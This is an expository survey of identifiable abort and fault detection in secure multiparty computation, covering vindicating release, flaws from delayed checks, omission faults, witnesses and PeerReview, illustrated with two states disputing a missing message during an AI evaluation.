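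Ishai, Ostrovsky and Seyalioglu proved in *Identifying Cheaters without an Honest Majority* (2012) that, without an honest majority, information-theoretic protocols cannot in general provide identifiable abort, even with a broadcast channel and a separate trusted party to help each pair of parties. The same help is enough if the honest parties only need to know that someone cheated. Protocols can also identify the cheater if the adversary's computing power is limited, as the 1987 method showed.

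The result does not rule out a setup that involves more than two parties at a time. Ishai and colleagues (2014) gave every party its own secret key for checking the same signature. The dealer chooses these keys so that if one honest party accepts a signature, all honest parties accept it. With such a signature on the number 20, party 3 could have checked party 1's message itself. Brandt, Maier and colleagues (2020) then worked out how many parties a setup must link, depending on how many may be corrupted, and *Tight Setup Bounds for Identifiable Abort* (Brandt, 2021) sharpened the limits.

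An outside judge can face the same difficulty as party 3. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Seyalioglu consider a server that collects shares from several clients and reconstructs a secret. If two of four clients are corrupted, they can invent a different secret, split it into four shares, and submit two of them. The server then has two pairs of shares and cannot tell from them which pair is genuine.

The server can still tell each honest client which shares were altered. All honest clients then receive the same list of cheaters. Corrupted clients may receive a different list, and the server never learns which list is right.

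### Revealing only what is in dispute

In Cohen and colleagues' technique, called vindicating release, a suspected party clears itself by opening a few selected values in a fixed order. One example is opening the key of a disputed tag. They credit Baum and colleagues with first seeing that this identifies the cheater.

Another example is multiplication in the preparation phase. Suppose party 1 has the random number 20 and party 2 has a secret bit, which is 0 or 1. They each want a number such that the two add up to 20 times the bit, modulo 101. Party 1 picks 30 and keeps it. It then offers two messages by oblivious transfer, 71 for the bit 0 and 91 for the bit 1. If the bit is 0, party 2 takes 71, and the numbers add up to 101, which is 0 modulo 101. If the bit is 1, it takes 91, and they add up to 121, which is 20 modulo 101. Party 1 never learns which message party 2 took.

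To multiply by a larger number, party 2 breaks the number into bits, and the parties run one transfer for each bit. Party 1 has to use 20 in every transfer. If it uses 21 in one of them, a consistency check can detect this, and party 2 complains. But party 2 could also complain when party 1 has been honest.

To clear itself, party 1 opens both messages in every transfer. The difference between them should be 20, as it is for 91 and 71. If one difference is 21, everyone identifies party 1. If all of them are 20 and fit the other values party 1 sent for the check, the complaint was false and everyone identifies party 2. If party 2 also has to open its side, it commits to the messages it received, then party 1 opens its messages, and party 2 reveals what it committed to only after party 1 has turned out to be honest.

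This exposes party 1's number, so it is safe only for random numbers that party 1 can throw away. Cohen and colleagues call this weaker guarantee input-revealing identifiable abort and use it in the preparation phase, where there are no real inputs to reveal. In the main computation the parties open only tags and keys, so the whole protocol has ordinary identifiable abort.

### Carrying on with the same key

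In threshold signing, a group signs with a secret key that no member holds in full. This needs more care because the key has to survive a failed attempt. Cohen and colleagues adapted a three-round protocol for ECDSA, a widely used type of digital signature, so that the group can identify a cheater and still use the key.

In the first stage of the protocol, the parties generate random masks and use random values in place of their key shares. If a check fails at this stage, the parties open a mask to find the cheater. This does not expose the key because they have not yet used the mask with it.

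If all the checks pass, each party replaces its stand-in with its real key share by publishing the difference between the two. For a key share of 10 and a stand-in of 37, the difference is −27, or 74 on the clock. Nobody can learn anything about the key share from 74, since the stand-in is random and remains secret.

The parties then publish the numbers that make up the signature. If the signature is invalid, they can no longer open the masks, because that would expose the key, as in the example with 72. But by then every party has publicly committed to all its private values. Each party must prove in zero knowledge that the numbers it published follow from those values, and the others identify any party that cannot. The parties need these proofs only after a failure.

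Either way, the key remains secret and the group can try again. Cohen and colleagues call this an "identifiable failure" rather than an abort, because after an abort the parties would abandon everything they had set up.

Newer signature schemes can make the checks simpler. *LaTSEC* (2026) describes a threshold scheme based on lattices, a type of mathematics used to resist attacks by quantum computers. Each signer contributes a partial response that must satisfy a public equation and stay below a size limit. Anyone can check each response separately, so nobody has to reveal a secret key to settle a dispute. *LaTSEC* proves that an adversary's chance of defeating the identification is at most 3 · 2^(−κ), where κ is the security parameter, or about 1 in 10^38 for κ = 128.

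### What identification costs

Cohen and colleagues compared their preparation phase with equivalent protocols that do not identify cheaters. Theirs needs about 50% more bandwidth and three more rounds if nobody causes an abort, and about 100% more bandwidth and six more rounds if somebody does. The increase after an abort comes from opening values. Their signing protocol needs about three times the bandwidth of the one it builds on. It takes seven rounds, which they say is fewer than many signing protocols already in use.

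These figures leave out the overhead of broadcasting, which matters because the modified protocols broadcast everything, while the original ones send private messages. Without a bulletin board or a blockchain, the number of rounds needed for a single broadcast grows with the number of parties. Baum and colleagues claim an advantage because their preparation phase needs essentially no extra communication in an honest run, and the parties broadcast private messages only if somebody complains. But a corrupted party can complain about every message and force the parties to broadcast them all.

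In the main computation of Baum and colleagues' protocol, each of the n parties sends about 2(n − 1) numbers per multiplication. In the fastest comparable protocol that does not identify cheaters, each party sends about 4, however many parties there are. Both figures are about 4 with three parties, but with 101 parties the first rises to about 200.

A group spread across the world may care more about the number of rounds, because each one adds a delay. In earlier practical protocols with identifiable abort, this number grew with the length of the longest chain of multiplications. The protocol by Baum, Orsini and colleagues uses a fixed number of rounds for any computation. To do this, the parties jointly produce a garbled circuit, which requires a lot of broadcasting. For three parties and 128-bit keys, broadcasting the shares of the garbled circuit takes about 4,600 bits for each AND gate,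 which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. With a public bulletin board, outsiders can also check the result or identify the cheater.

For large groups, the biggest recent saving comes from *Multi-Committee MPC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which divides the computation into layers and gives each layer to a small committee whose size does not depend on the size of the whole group. Its protocol is the first with identifiable abort in this setting whose communication complexity stays constant as the group grows. The protocol identifies cheaters with a technique adapted from *MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rivinius, 2025), originally designed for clients that outsource their computation to servers and want to do very little work themselves.

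The overhead stays constant only if some fixed share of the parties, such as one in ten, is honest. If all but one may be corrupted, a small committee could easily consist entirely of corrupted parties. The reduction in overhead also depends on having many parties, so it would not help two states.

| Protocol | Cost | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, preparation phase | About 50% more bandwidth without an abort and 100% more with one | The parties broadcast every message |
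| Cohen and colleagues, threshold signing | About three times the bandwidth, with seven rounds in total | The parties discard the masks after a failed attempt |
| Baum and colleagues | About 2(n − 1) numbers per party for each multiplication | Complaints can force the parties to broadcast |
| Baum, Orsini and colleagues | A fixed number of rounds | The parties broadcast a large garbled circuit |
| Li and colleagues | Communication that stays constant as the group grows | A fixed share of the parties is honest |

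### When the checks leak secrets

Checking for cheaters can itself create a weakness. *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* (Brüggemann and Schneider, 2026) describes such weaknesses in several fast protocols for three or four parties, of which at most one may be corrupted. In these protocols, two parties can calculate each message. One sends the message, the other sends a hash of it, and the recipient checks that they match. To save time, the parties postpone all these checks until just before they reveal the result.

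The delay gives a cheater time to use the wrong data it has sent. A simplified example on the clock with 101 hours shows how:

1. Parties A and B both know a secret mask, 8. They are each supposed to calculate 95 − 8x for party C, where x is 10. The correct message is 15.
2. Party C has earlier sent party A a wrong number, so party A believes that x is 11. Nobody has checked this yet.
3. Party A calculates 95 − 88 and sends 7. Party B sends the hash of 15.
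4. Party C knows that it raised x by 1, so the correct message must be 7 plus the mask. It hashes 7, 8, 9 and so on until it reaches 15 and the hashes match. The mask is therefore 8.

If the parties had used this mask to hide the number 42 as 50, party C could now subtract 8 to recover 42. The delayed comparison still shows that somebody cheated, but by then party C has the secret. If the parties had checked each message immediately, they would have stopped before party A used the wrong number.

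Brüggemann and Schneider carried out attacks of this kind on Trident, Fantastic Four and Quad. A fourth protocol, SWIFT, leaves some details open, and at least one way of filling them in is insecure. All four protocols came with security proofs, but the proofs covered a simpler version that checks every message as soon as it arrives. The papers described the postponed checks only in the surrounding text, and later designers copied the idea of postponing checks from earlier papers.

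Working software also had the flaw, including MP-SPDZ, the most popular framework for secure computation. Brüggemann and Schneider told the maintainers, who dealt with the problem before the attack became public.

Their repair replaces the separate comparisons with one small secure computation, which outputs a single bit indicating whether any comparison failed, but not which one. This stops the leak with little overhead, but it also withholds detail that could help trace the cheater. In the variant of Fantastic Four that guarantees a result despite cheating, the repair's overhead grows with the depth of the computation.

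### When there is no message to check

Proofs, replays, signatures and tags all require a message to examine. A party that sends nothing produces no false proof or incorrect tag, so protocols need a separate rule for silence.

In Baum and colleagues' protocol, a party that has not received a message broadcasts a complaint against the sender. The sender must then broadcast the message with a valid signature, or everyone identifies the sender as the cheater. An honest sender can therefore clear itself even if the complaint was false.

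The procedure makes a private message public. In theory this does no harm, because a complaint in a synchronous network means that the sender or the recipient is corrupted, so the adversary already knows the message. But if the network loses messages, two honest parties could end up in the procedure and disclose a private message to everyone else.

If the missing message was a broadcast, the parties cannot ask for it again. Cohen and colleagues state the usual convention that the other parties abort and identify the silent party as a cheater as soon as the time limit for the message has passed. Under this rule, State A would be named as the cheater in the evaluation between the two states, whatever had stopped the machine.

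## Who can be blamed when there are only two parties?

Most methods for tracing a cheater exist to convince a third party. When party 2 rejected a tag, it knew at once that party 1 had cheated, and only party 3 needed the opened commitments and recalculated keys. With two parties there is nobody else to convince, so most of these methods are unnecessary.

Aumann and Lindell describe a simple case in which party 2 finishes a computation and has to send party 1 its result. Suppose the result is 70 on the clock with 101 hours. Party 1 has chosen a random mask, 50, and a key, (7, 5), and has entered both into the computation along with its input. Party 2 therefore sees only the masked result, 70 + 50, which is 19 on the clock, and its tag, 7 × 19 + 5, which is 37. Party 2 sends both numbers to party 1, which checks the tag and subtracts the mask. If party 2 changes the 19 to 20, it needs the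 tag 44, which it can only guess. If it guesses wrong, party 1 rejects the message and outputs "abort_2".

The same trick works for any two-party protocol that lets an honest party end with only a message that there is no result. The party outputs the other party's number instead. In a synchronous network, a run between two honest parties succeeds, so if an honest party's run fails, the other party must have departed from the protocol. The requirement that all honest parties agree on the culprit is also met, because only one party is honest in a failed run.

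Knowing who caused an abort can even let the honest party still get a result. Cohen and Lindell consider fair protocols, in which neither party learns the result unless both do. If such a protocol aborts, the honest party can do the calculation alone, using a default value for the other's input. A millionaire, for example, could assume that the other has nothing. In a larger group, the honest parties may not know whose input to replace, and in an election they might throw out an honest person's vote. This method doesn't help with the evaluation between the two states, because a missing AI model has no sensible default.

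### Three things the honest party takes for granted

Suppose State B expects a progress message at noon, the network's time limit is ten seconds, and nothing has arrived by 12:00:10. State B concludes that State A broke the protocol. It assumes that its own machine and the link work and that the clocks are right.

If State B's server froze at 12:00:03 and restarted six seconds later, it could have lost a message that arrived at 12:00:04. Formally, State B is then the corrupted party, and the definition doesn't guarantee that accusations a corrupted party makes are correct. The guarantee is only that if State B followed the protocol, the other party did not. This still holds, but State B can't rely on it because it has no certain way to check whether it followed the protocol.

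If the link lost the message, neither state departed from the protocol, but each sincerely and wrongly blames the other, State B because no message arrived and State A because no reply did. The synchronous model rules this case out, but it can happen on real networks. The blog post *On Identifiable Aborts* (2022) points out that the two sides of a partition may each believe that the other has crashed, and that an attacker can produce the same effect by flooding a machine with traffic until it stops answering.

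A wrong clock can cause the same failure even when the link works perfectly. Suppose the message is due to leave at noon and takes four seconds to arrive. If State B's clock is seven seconds fast, it shows 12:00:11 when the message arrives, and State B has already given up. If State A's clock is instead seven seconds slow, the message leaves at 12:00:07 and arrives at 12:00:11. This time State A is at fault, although it recorded sending the message on time.

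State B can test some of this by checking whether other websites still answer and comparing its clock with a public time service. Such tests may satisfy State B's own engineers, but anyone else has to take State B's word for the results.

### Two runs that look the same from outside

Now suppose the states take their dispute to an outsider, such as an ally or an international body, which has only their statements as evidence.

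| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | State A never sent the message | State A sent the message, and State B received it and deleted it |
| State A's statement | "We sent it." | "We sent it." |
| State B's statement | "Nothing arrived." | "Nothing arrived." |

Any rule for assigning blame from these statements must treat both runs alike. Blaming State A is wrong in run 2, and blaming State B is wrong in run 1. A random rule that blames State A with probability p and State B otherwise is wrong with probability 1 − p in run 1 and p in run 2, and one of these is at least a half. The only rule that never accuses an innocent state is to accuse neither. The same statements could also come from a third run, in which the link lost the message and both statements are true, so the outsider can't even conclude that somebody is lying.

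A server that rebuilds a secret from shares held by its clients faces the same problem. Ishai and colleagues proved in 2012 that if half the clients may cheat, every such scheme has an attack that defeats identification with probability above one quarter. This includes the case of two clients, where a single cheater is half the group. In a larger group the server can advise each client separately, but with two clients it could only tell each to blame the other.

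Signatures provide evidence about messages that were sent. If State A signs two different scores for the same run, State B can show both to anyone who has State A's registered public key, and State A can't explain them away. Asharov and Orlandi build such evidence into a protocol by adding two algorithms. Blame turns the honest party's record into a certificate without exposing its secret input. Judgement takes the certificate and outputs either the cheater's identity or "none". The judge doesn't have to question either party, and nobody can produce a valid certificate against an honest party, except with negligible probability.

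Public proof also makes cheating less attractive. Let U_h be what a party gains from an honest run, U_c what it gains from cheating successfully, and U_f what it gets if the other side catches it. Asharov and Orlandi calculate that honesty pays if the probability of detection, ε, satisfies

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f).

Suppose an honest run is worth 10 to a party and successful cheating is worth 20. If only the partner learns of a failed attempt, the cheater gets 5, and the probability of detection ε must exceed 10/15, or about 67%, to deter cheating. If everyone learns of it and the cheater gets −80, ε only has to exceed 10/100, or 10%. In the protocol with garbled circuits, where party 2 inspects all copies but one, the first case requires four copies and the second requires two.

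But a signature proves who signed a message, not when or whether the signer sent it. In run 1, State A could sign the missing message an hour late and claim to have sent it at noon. The states could agree that State B will sign a receipt for every message it gets, which would protect State A in run 2 as long as State B cooperates. If no receipt comes, it may have been lost or never sent, so State A is in the same position State B was in before.

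A message with an invalid signature is no better evidence than silence. An outsider can check that State A's key did not produce the signature, but cannot tell who did. *On Identifiable Aborts* treats this as a trick question for protocol designers, because a rule that punishes the apparent sender would let anyone frame State A. Even a valid signature can mislead if the message doesn't identify the run it belongs to. State B could take a score that State A signed last month and present it as a second, contradictory score for today.

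### Whose fault is a missing message?

Cryptographers have a model for parties that follow the protocol but lose messages. In *Realistic Failures in Secure Multi-party Computation* (2009), Zikas, Hauser and Maurer object to the usual model of a crash, in which a machine stops forever, because in practice somebody soon repairs or replaces the machine. They consider more ordinary failures, such as a computer that drops messages while restarting, a router whose buffer overflows, or a thunderstorm that makes a link unstable.

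Omission corruption has two types, and a party can suffer from both at once. The adversary can block any outgoing message of a send-omission corrupted party and any incoming message of a receive-omission corrupted party. It does not see the messages or control what the party does in either case, whereas it fully controls an actively corrupted party.

The model has no separate category for a broken link. If a message from State A to State B disappears, the loss must count as either a send-omission by State A or a receive-omission by State B. A state can therefore be labelled "corrupted" even if its equipment and staff did everything right.

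If a party expects a message and gets nothing, either the sender is actively corrupted or send-omission corrupted, or the party itself is receive-omission corrupted. Zikas and colleagues point out that the party cannot tell which from the silence alone. If there are other parties, it can find out whether it is the one at fault.

### Asking the others

Their solution is a small protocol called FixReceive, which replaces each direct message with a round of relaying. Of the n parties, at most t_a are actively corrupted, t_ρ receive-omission corrupted and t_σ send-omission corrupted.

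1. The sender sends its message to every party.
2. Every party forwards what it got to the receiver. A party that got nothing sends a special note meaning "no value".
3. The receiver counts the replies, including notes. If there are fewer than n − t_a − t_σ, it concludes that it is losing incoming messages. It tells the others and stops taking part, which makes it a "zombie".
4. If there are enough replies and more than t_a of them contain the same message, the receiver accepts that message. Otherwise it records that the sender failed.

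Replies that report "no value" help a receiver tell whether it or the sender is at fault. Only actively corrupted and send-omission corrupted parties can fail to send a reply, so a receiver whose connection works must hear from at least n − t_a − t_σ parties. If it hears from fewer, the fault is its own. If it hears from enough parties but most report "no value", its connection is good enough and the sender is to blame.

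Take six parties with at most one of each type. The receiver should get at least 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 replies. If the sender did its job, at most one of these four is a lie and at most one is a "no value" note from a party that lost the message. That leaves two true copies, which is one more than a single liar could fake. In general, the receiver gets at least n − 2t_a − t_ρ − t_σ true copies and needs more than t_a, so FixReceive works if

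3t_a + t_ρ + t_σ < n.

So far only the receiver knows that the sender failed. Zikas and colleagues add a layer that lets everyone see the failure. The sender and receiver first agree on a secret random number, say 47. To send 20, the sender broadcasts 67. Everyone can see whether the broadcast took place, but only the receiver can subtract 47 to recover the 20. If the sender fails to broadcast, every party still taking part knows that the sender is corrupted.

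The weak point is the step where two parties agree on the secret number. If this step fails, the others sometimes learn only that at least one of the two is corrupted. They then exclude both and continue without them, which is reasonable in a large group but would leave nobody in a group of two.

Zikas and colleagues also prove that the same inequality determines when a group can complete any perfectly secure computation, meaning one with no chance of error even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The inequality is a condition for completing the computation, not for assigning blame. For n = 2, it allows no actively corrupted party, and it allows either t_ρ or t_σ to be 1, but not both. The designers of a two-party system would therefore have to assume in advance that only sending can fail or that only receiving can fail, which already settles who is at fault for a missing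 message. Two parties can still compute securely when one of them may cheat, but they must rely on limits to computing power and accept that the run may abort.

Signatures reduce the number of honest parties needed for a simpler task, agreeing on a common value. In *Optimal Consensus in the Presence of Overlapping Faults and Total Omission*, Loss, Shi and Stern give a protocol that requires only 2t + r + s < n, where n is the number of parties and t, r and s are the numbers with active, receive-omission and send-omission corruptions. With two parties, the protocol still cannot tolerate an active cheater.

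The protocol also helps senders discover their own faults. Parties that did not get a message complain to the sender and to each other, and pass on the complaints they have heard. A sender that hears enough complaints learns that its messages are not getting out and becomes a "ghost". If the adversary blocks most of the sender's incoming messages to hide the complaints, the sender notices the blocking and becomes a zombie.

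### Adding witnesses to the two-state evaluation

The two states could borrow the relay idea by bringing in a witness, a third party that passes on messages without seeing the secrets in them. The enclave would send each signed and encrypted progress message both directly to State B and to the witness. The witness would forward it, or send a signed note if nothing came. In hour 15, when the direct messages stop, State B could then find itself in one of three situations:

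- The witness forwards the missing message. State A sent it, and only the direct link has failed.
- The witness sends a note that it got nothing. State B can evidently still receive messages, so the trouble is probably on State A's side.
- The witness sends nothing either. State B should first suspect its own connection.

The second situation is still open to dispute because the witness is now the party that expected a message and got nothing. It may have lost the message itself, or it may be lying to help one of the states. An outsider who trusts the witness's honesty and equipment can use its records to tell run 1 from run 2, but one who suspects that the witness works for State B gains only another disputed statement.

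With several witnesses, no particular one has to be assumed reliable. Suppose there are five, and at most two are unreliable, whether they lie, lose messages or have a bad connection. State A has to send every message to all five. If three or more report that nothing arrived on time, at least one of them is reliable, so State A failed to send the message as required. If three or more report that it did arrive, at least one reliable witness received it. One of the two groups always has at least three members, because each witness reports one or the other, and an outsider can count a missing report as "nothing arrived".

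A single copy with the enclave's signature would prove that the message exists. But a dishonest witness could accept a late copy and backdate it, so the outsider still needs three witnesses to establish the time.

The witnesses can expose a false denial in a similar way. If three of them received the message and forwarded it to State B, at least one of the three is reliable, so State B should have the message. If State B claims it received nothing, the fault is on its side.

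However, this only places the problem on State B's side. It doesn't show whether State B is lying or its receiving equipment has failed. Similarly, if all five witnesses stop hearing from State A, they cannot tell a withdrawal from a crash or a broken cable. State B may even have caused the silence by flooding State A's connection. The witnesses would then correctly report that State A had gone quiet, and the outsider would wrongly blame State A. Such an attack is easy to notice, so State A could probably show that it took place, though not who was behind it.

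All this also depends on the limit of two unreliable witnesses, and a number may be the wrong way to express that limit. Five witnesses in one data centre can all fail in the same power cut, and three run by State B's allies may lie together. Brazitikos and Zikas, in *General Adversary Structures in Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation*, study a more flexible model, which lists the combinations of parties that may fail together instead of setting a maximum number. Such a list would be more useful to the two states than a maximum, since they could choose witnesses whose failures have little in common. The states would still need a time limit, because Brazitikos and Zikas assume a synchronous network and say that nobody has studied these feasibility questions for other kinds of network.

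### Putting every message on a public board

Some protocols go further and replace private relays with a bulletin board that everyone can read. In *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation*, by Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, several servers compute on their clients' secret data and send all their messages through such a board. Each server's secret shares have public commitments. To reveal a value during the computation, the servers post their shares of it with the information that opens the commitments. A judge, who can be any outsider, repeats the public part of the calculation and blames every server that has not posted a valid opening.

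Except with negligible probability, the judge never blames an honest server, even if all the other servers are corrupted. If any t of the n servers are enough to reconstruct a value, an abort exposes more than n − t culprits. When there are only two servers and both are needed, an abort therefore exposes at least one culprit.

The board's great advantage for an outsider is that everyone can see when a server fails to post. If a server should have posted by noon and the board has no entry, the server cannot claim that its partner deleted the message. But Rivinius and colleagues assume an ideal board that accepts every post and shows it to everybody. On a real board, State A could claim that it posted the message and that the operator dropped it, and an outsider would again have two statements and no way to choose between them. The states could have several independent operators keep copies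 of the board, but these operators would then be witnesses, and the outsider would have to decide how many of them could be unreliable.

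## Which kinds of failure leave evidence behind?

An outsider can settle a dispute between the two states if one has signed contradictory messages, but if a state fails to send a message, the outsider has only their conflicting accounts. *The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) explains this difference for any protocol and any number of parties.

Evidence can be treated as a way of ruling out possible histories. A history is a complete account of who sent and received which messages. At the start of a run, many histories are possible. When a party receives a message, it can rule out every history in which nobody sent that message. Once it has ruled out every history in which State A followed the protocol, the party knows that State A broke the protocol.

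The party's word alone can't convince others, since faulty parties can lie, so evidence consists of signed messages, which anyone can check. State A's signature on a message proves that State A sent it, and a signed reply that contains an earlier message proves that the replying party received it. If a party never sends a message, there is no signed copy to use as evidence.

In the paper's example, parties F and H each send party D a number from 1 to 10, and D adds the numbers and reports the total to an observer, K. K receives 23. The total can't exceed 20, so somebody broke the protocol, but several histories fit:

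- F sent 18 and H sent 5.
- F sent 7 and H sent 16.
- F sent 7 and H sent 5, and D reported 23 instead of 12.

K knows only that at least one of the three is faulty. More signed messages could narrow this down. If D can show a 16 that H signed, K can blame H. If F and H have signed receipts from D for 7 and 5, K can blame D.

### Four classes of fault

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov sort faults by what a group of correct parties could conclude about a set of suspects if the group pooled everything it knew.

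| Class | What the correct parties can conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unobservable | Perhaps everyone followed the protocol | D reports 13 instead of 12, and K sees only the 13 |
| Ambiguous | Somebody is faulty, but perhaps none of the suspects | K receives 23 and suspects only F |
| Omission | A suspect is faulty, but only a missing message shows it | F and H send their numbers correctly, and D never reports a total |
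| Commission | A suspect is faulty, and the existing messages are enough to show it | K receives 23 and suspects D, F and H |

No method can detect faults in the first two classes, because the same observations could occur if the suspects were innocent. If F sends 7, H sends 6 and D correctly reports 13, K sees what it would see if H had sent 5 and D had miscalculated 7 + 5 as 13. Any method by which K would accuse D of the miscalculation would also lead K to accuse D when its sum is correct.

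K can turn the ambiguous case into a detectable one by suspecting all three parties instead of only F, but this makes the accusation less precise. The two states' dispute over a missing message is also ambiguous if the link is known to work.

### What counts as detection

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov prove that faults in the other two classes are detectable, whatever the original protocol does. Their definition of detection mainly requires that, for every such fault, some correct party eventually settles on a faulty suspect and keeps accusing it, and that no correct party remains accused forever.

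The second requirement still allows a method to accuse an innocent party many times, as long as it withdraws each accusation. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov accept this because the problem would otherwise be unsolvable in an asynchronous network, where a slow message looks like an omission until it arrives.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also assume that every message eventually arrives. In their model, a broken cable can delay messages for a week, but it can't stay broken and block them forever. This lets them blame a permanently missing message on a party rather than the network. But the model sets no deadline for delivery, so an observer can never declare an omission final. They note that if the limits on communication and processing times were known, the parties could establish an omission in finite time and suspect the culprit forever.

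### What detection costs

Detection requires extra messages. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov consider n parties, of which at most f may be faulty, and calculate the worst-case number of messages the correct parties must send for each message in the original protocol.

| Class | Messages needed | Messages needed if all correct parties must accuse the same suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | f + 2 | f + 2 |
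| Omission | 3f + 4 | (n − 1)² |

With ten parties, up to five of them faulty, detecting commission faults takes 7 messages with or without agreement. Detecting omission faults takes 19 messages without agreement and 81 with it.

A correct party can detect a commission fault only if it sees both of the messages that contradict each other. Copying every message to the same f + 1 parties, at least one of which is correct, ensures this with the fewest messages. Each message is then sent f + 2 times, including the original delivery.

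For omissions, a party that receives a copy can't know whether the original arrived, so it forwards the message to the recipient, who sends a copy back. Each of the f + 1 helpers adds three messages, so the total with the original delivery is 3(f + 1) + 1 = 3f + 4.

Agreement adds no overhead to detecting commission faults because the parties have to circulate each proof only once. But a suspicion of omission can arise and disappear with every message, and all correct parties have to track each change. The quadratic overhead applies when half or more of the parties may be faulty.

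All these formulas require n to be greater than f + 2, so if one party may be faulty, they apply only to groups of at least four, such as the two states and two witnesses.

### How PeerReview works

Two years earlier, *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) had presented a working system that adds fault detection to existing software. The paper explains it with the example of a server, B, that has 10 units of storage to lend and lends 5 to client A and 8 to client C. Each client sees a normal reply, but B has lent 13 units, more than it has.

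PeerReview catches this in six steps:

1. **Logging.** Each machine records every message it sends or receives in a log. Entry k has a number s, a type t (such as "sent" or "received") and contents c. Its hash also covers the previous entry's hash: h_k = H(h_(k−1), s_k, t_k, H(c_k)). Changing an old entry would therefore change every later hash.
2. **Sending.** When B sends a message, it attaches a signed copy of its latest hash. This commits B to having logged the message and to everything earlier in the log.
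3. **Acknowledging.** The recipient logs the message and returns its own signed hash. Each side can now prove that the other logged the exchange. B can't invent an incoming message, because the entry has to include the sender's signature.
4. **Comparing.** The clients pass B's signed hashes to a few machines assigned to check B. These auditors ask B for the log entries that connect the hashes. If B has kept one log for A and another for C, it can't produce a single chain that contains both.
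5. **Replaying.** The auditors feed the logged inputs to a clean copy of B's software and compare its outputs with those in the log. The clean copy would not lend 8 units when only 5 were left.
6. **Challenging.** If B doesn't acknowledge a message or hand over its log, the auditors send it a challenge that any correct machine could answer. The challenge contains either the unacknowledged message or two signed hashes that prove the requested entries exist.

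Haeberlen and colleagues call their auditors witnesses. Those auditors read the logs in full, whereas the witnesses between the two states would never see the secrets.

The replay works only if the software always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Engineers therefore have to log random seeds and the times of events, much as a party must save its random numbers to recover from a crash.

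### Suspicion and proof

PeerReview gives each machine one of three verdicts. A machine is exposed if another machine has proof that it misbehaved, suspected if it has left a challenge unanswered, and trusted otherwise.

If B doesn't acknowledge a message from A, the auditors forward the message to B, and they suspect B if it still doesn't respond. Other machines then stop their normal dealings with B until it responds. If B acknowledges the message a week later, it becomes trusted again, whether its cable was broken or its operator ignored the message.

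An exposed machine can't recover in this way. If B has signed two hashes that don't fit into one log, no later message can reconcile them, and anyone can check the evidence even after B has deleted the log. However, PeerReview lets machines delete old log entries after some months, and a suspected machine may then become trusted again without ever having answered.

Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli argue in *Polygraph* that an auditor may suspect a silent party forever without proving it guilty. Their protocol, in which a group agrees on a common value, avoids this problem when honest members end up with different values. That can happen only if other members have signed conflicting messages, and these messages expose at least a third of the group. The protocol cannot guarantee that more will be exposed, because any additional cheaters could stay silent.

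Recent blockchain protocols still make much the same distinction. *Multimmit* (2026) treats two conflicting signed statements as proof of misbehavior. It treats an unanswered challenge as weaker evidence, because a correct party's answer may be late, and calls an omission "not even attributable". A single missing vote could have been lost by the network, as *SoK* (2026) points out, so some newer designs combine accusations over many time periods.

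Other systems treat a missing message as a fault once a deadline passes. *GeoShield* (2025), which protects control systems spread over several regions, declares an omission fault when a required message is late and a commission fault when signed messages are inconsistent. Its omission verdicts can be wrong if its assumptions about delays are wrong.

### What the experiments found

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service and a video streaming system. In the email test, three faulty machines held all the main copies of an object and reported that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer, although the machine that had stored the object and the one that asked for it were never online at the same time.

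In the streaming test, 100 clients were supposed to pass video on to each other, but one tried to receive it without forwarding any. PeerReview exposed this client, and the others stopped sending it video. A client that stays silent is normally only suspected. This one was presumably exposed because it had signed for the video it received and an audit could show that it had not passed it on. Signed receipts can turn an omission into a contradiction, but only while the party at fault keeps signing them.

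A second freeloader forwarded video only when challenged. It still received most of the content, but had to send more data than if it had cooperated from the start.

The overhead depended on the application:

- In the file system, the simplest request took 1,624 microseconds on average instead of 78, mostly because of the signatures.
- With two auditors per file server, capacity fell to about a third, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. When the servers postponed audits to quiet periods, they could handle short bursts at almost full speed.
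- With five auditors per machine, network traffic in the email service rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second per machine. Each log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour.

The number of auditors each machine needs limits how large a system can become. If a tenth of 1,000 machines may be faulty, each machine needs 100 auditors to guarantee that at least one is correct. But if the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance that some machine has only faulty auditors, nine are enough. The chance that nine randomly chosen auditors are all faulty is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, so the chance of this happening to any of the 1,000 machines is about one in a million.

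Signatures would add very little computation for the two states. A progress message every minute makes 1,440 messages in 24 hours, and at 1.5 milliseconds each, the signatures would take about two seconds in total. Replaying the evaluation would take far more computation, since the auditor would need eight GPUs for another 24 hours.

The auditor would also need the model's weights and the secret questions. Haeberlen and colleagues advise against auditing any part of a system that handles sensitive data. In the email service, they could audit the storage network without reading anyone's messages because the messages were encrypted. State B could audit the software that sends progress messages and controls the machine, but not the calculation that produces the score.

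PeerReview also can't verify what happens outside the messages. Haeberlen and colleagues give the examples of an overheating processor and a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. If State A reports that a GPU overheated, a signed log proves when State A made the report, but not that the GPU was hot.

### The four causes as evidence

In the evaluation between the two states, most of the possible causes produce the same kind of evidence.

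| Cause | What State B can observe | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Valid messages until hour 15, then silence | Omission |
| Crash | The same | Omission |
| Partition | The same | Appears as an omission, although both states may have followed the protocol |
| Hardware fault that stops the run | The same | Omission |
| Hardware fault that changes the score, with nothing to compare it with | An ordinary signed score | Unobservable |
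| Hardware fault that changes the score, with a contradictory record | Two signed records that cannot both be correct | Commission |

A challenge might separate some of the first four cases. If the link recovers, State A can answer, and the suspicion disappears. But if a GPU has burned out and the enclave has lost its working state, State A may be unable to supply the missing score even if it is willing. PeerReview would suspect it for as long as it would suspect a state that had withdrawn. This doesn't violate the accuracy requirement, because a machine that never recovers is faulty by definition.

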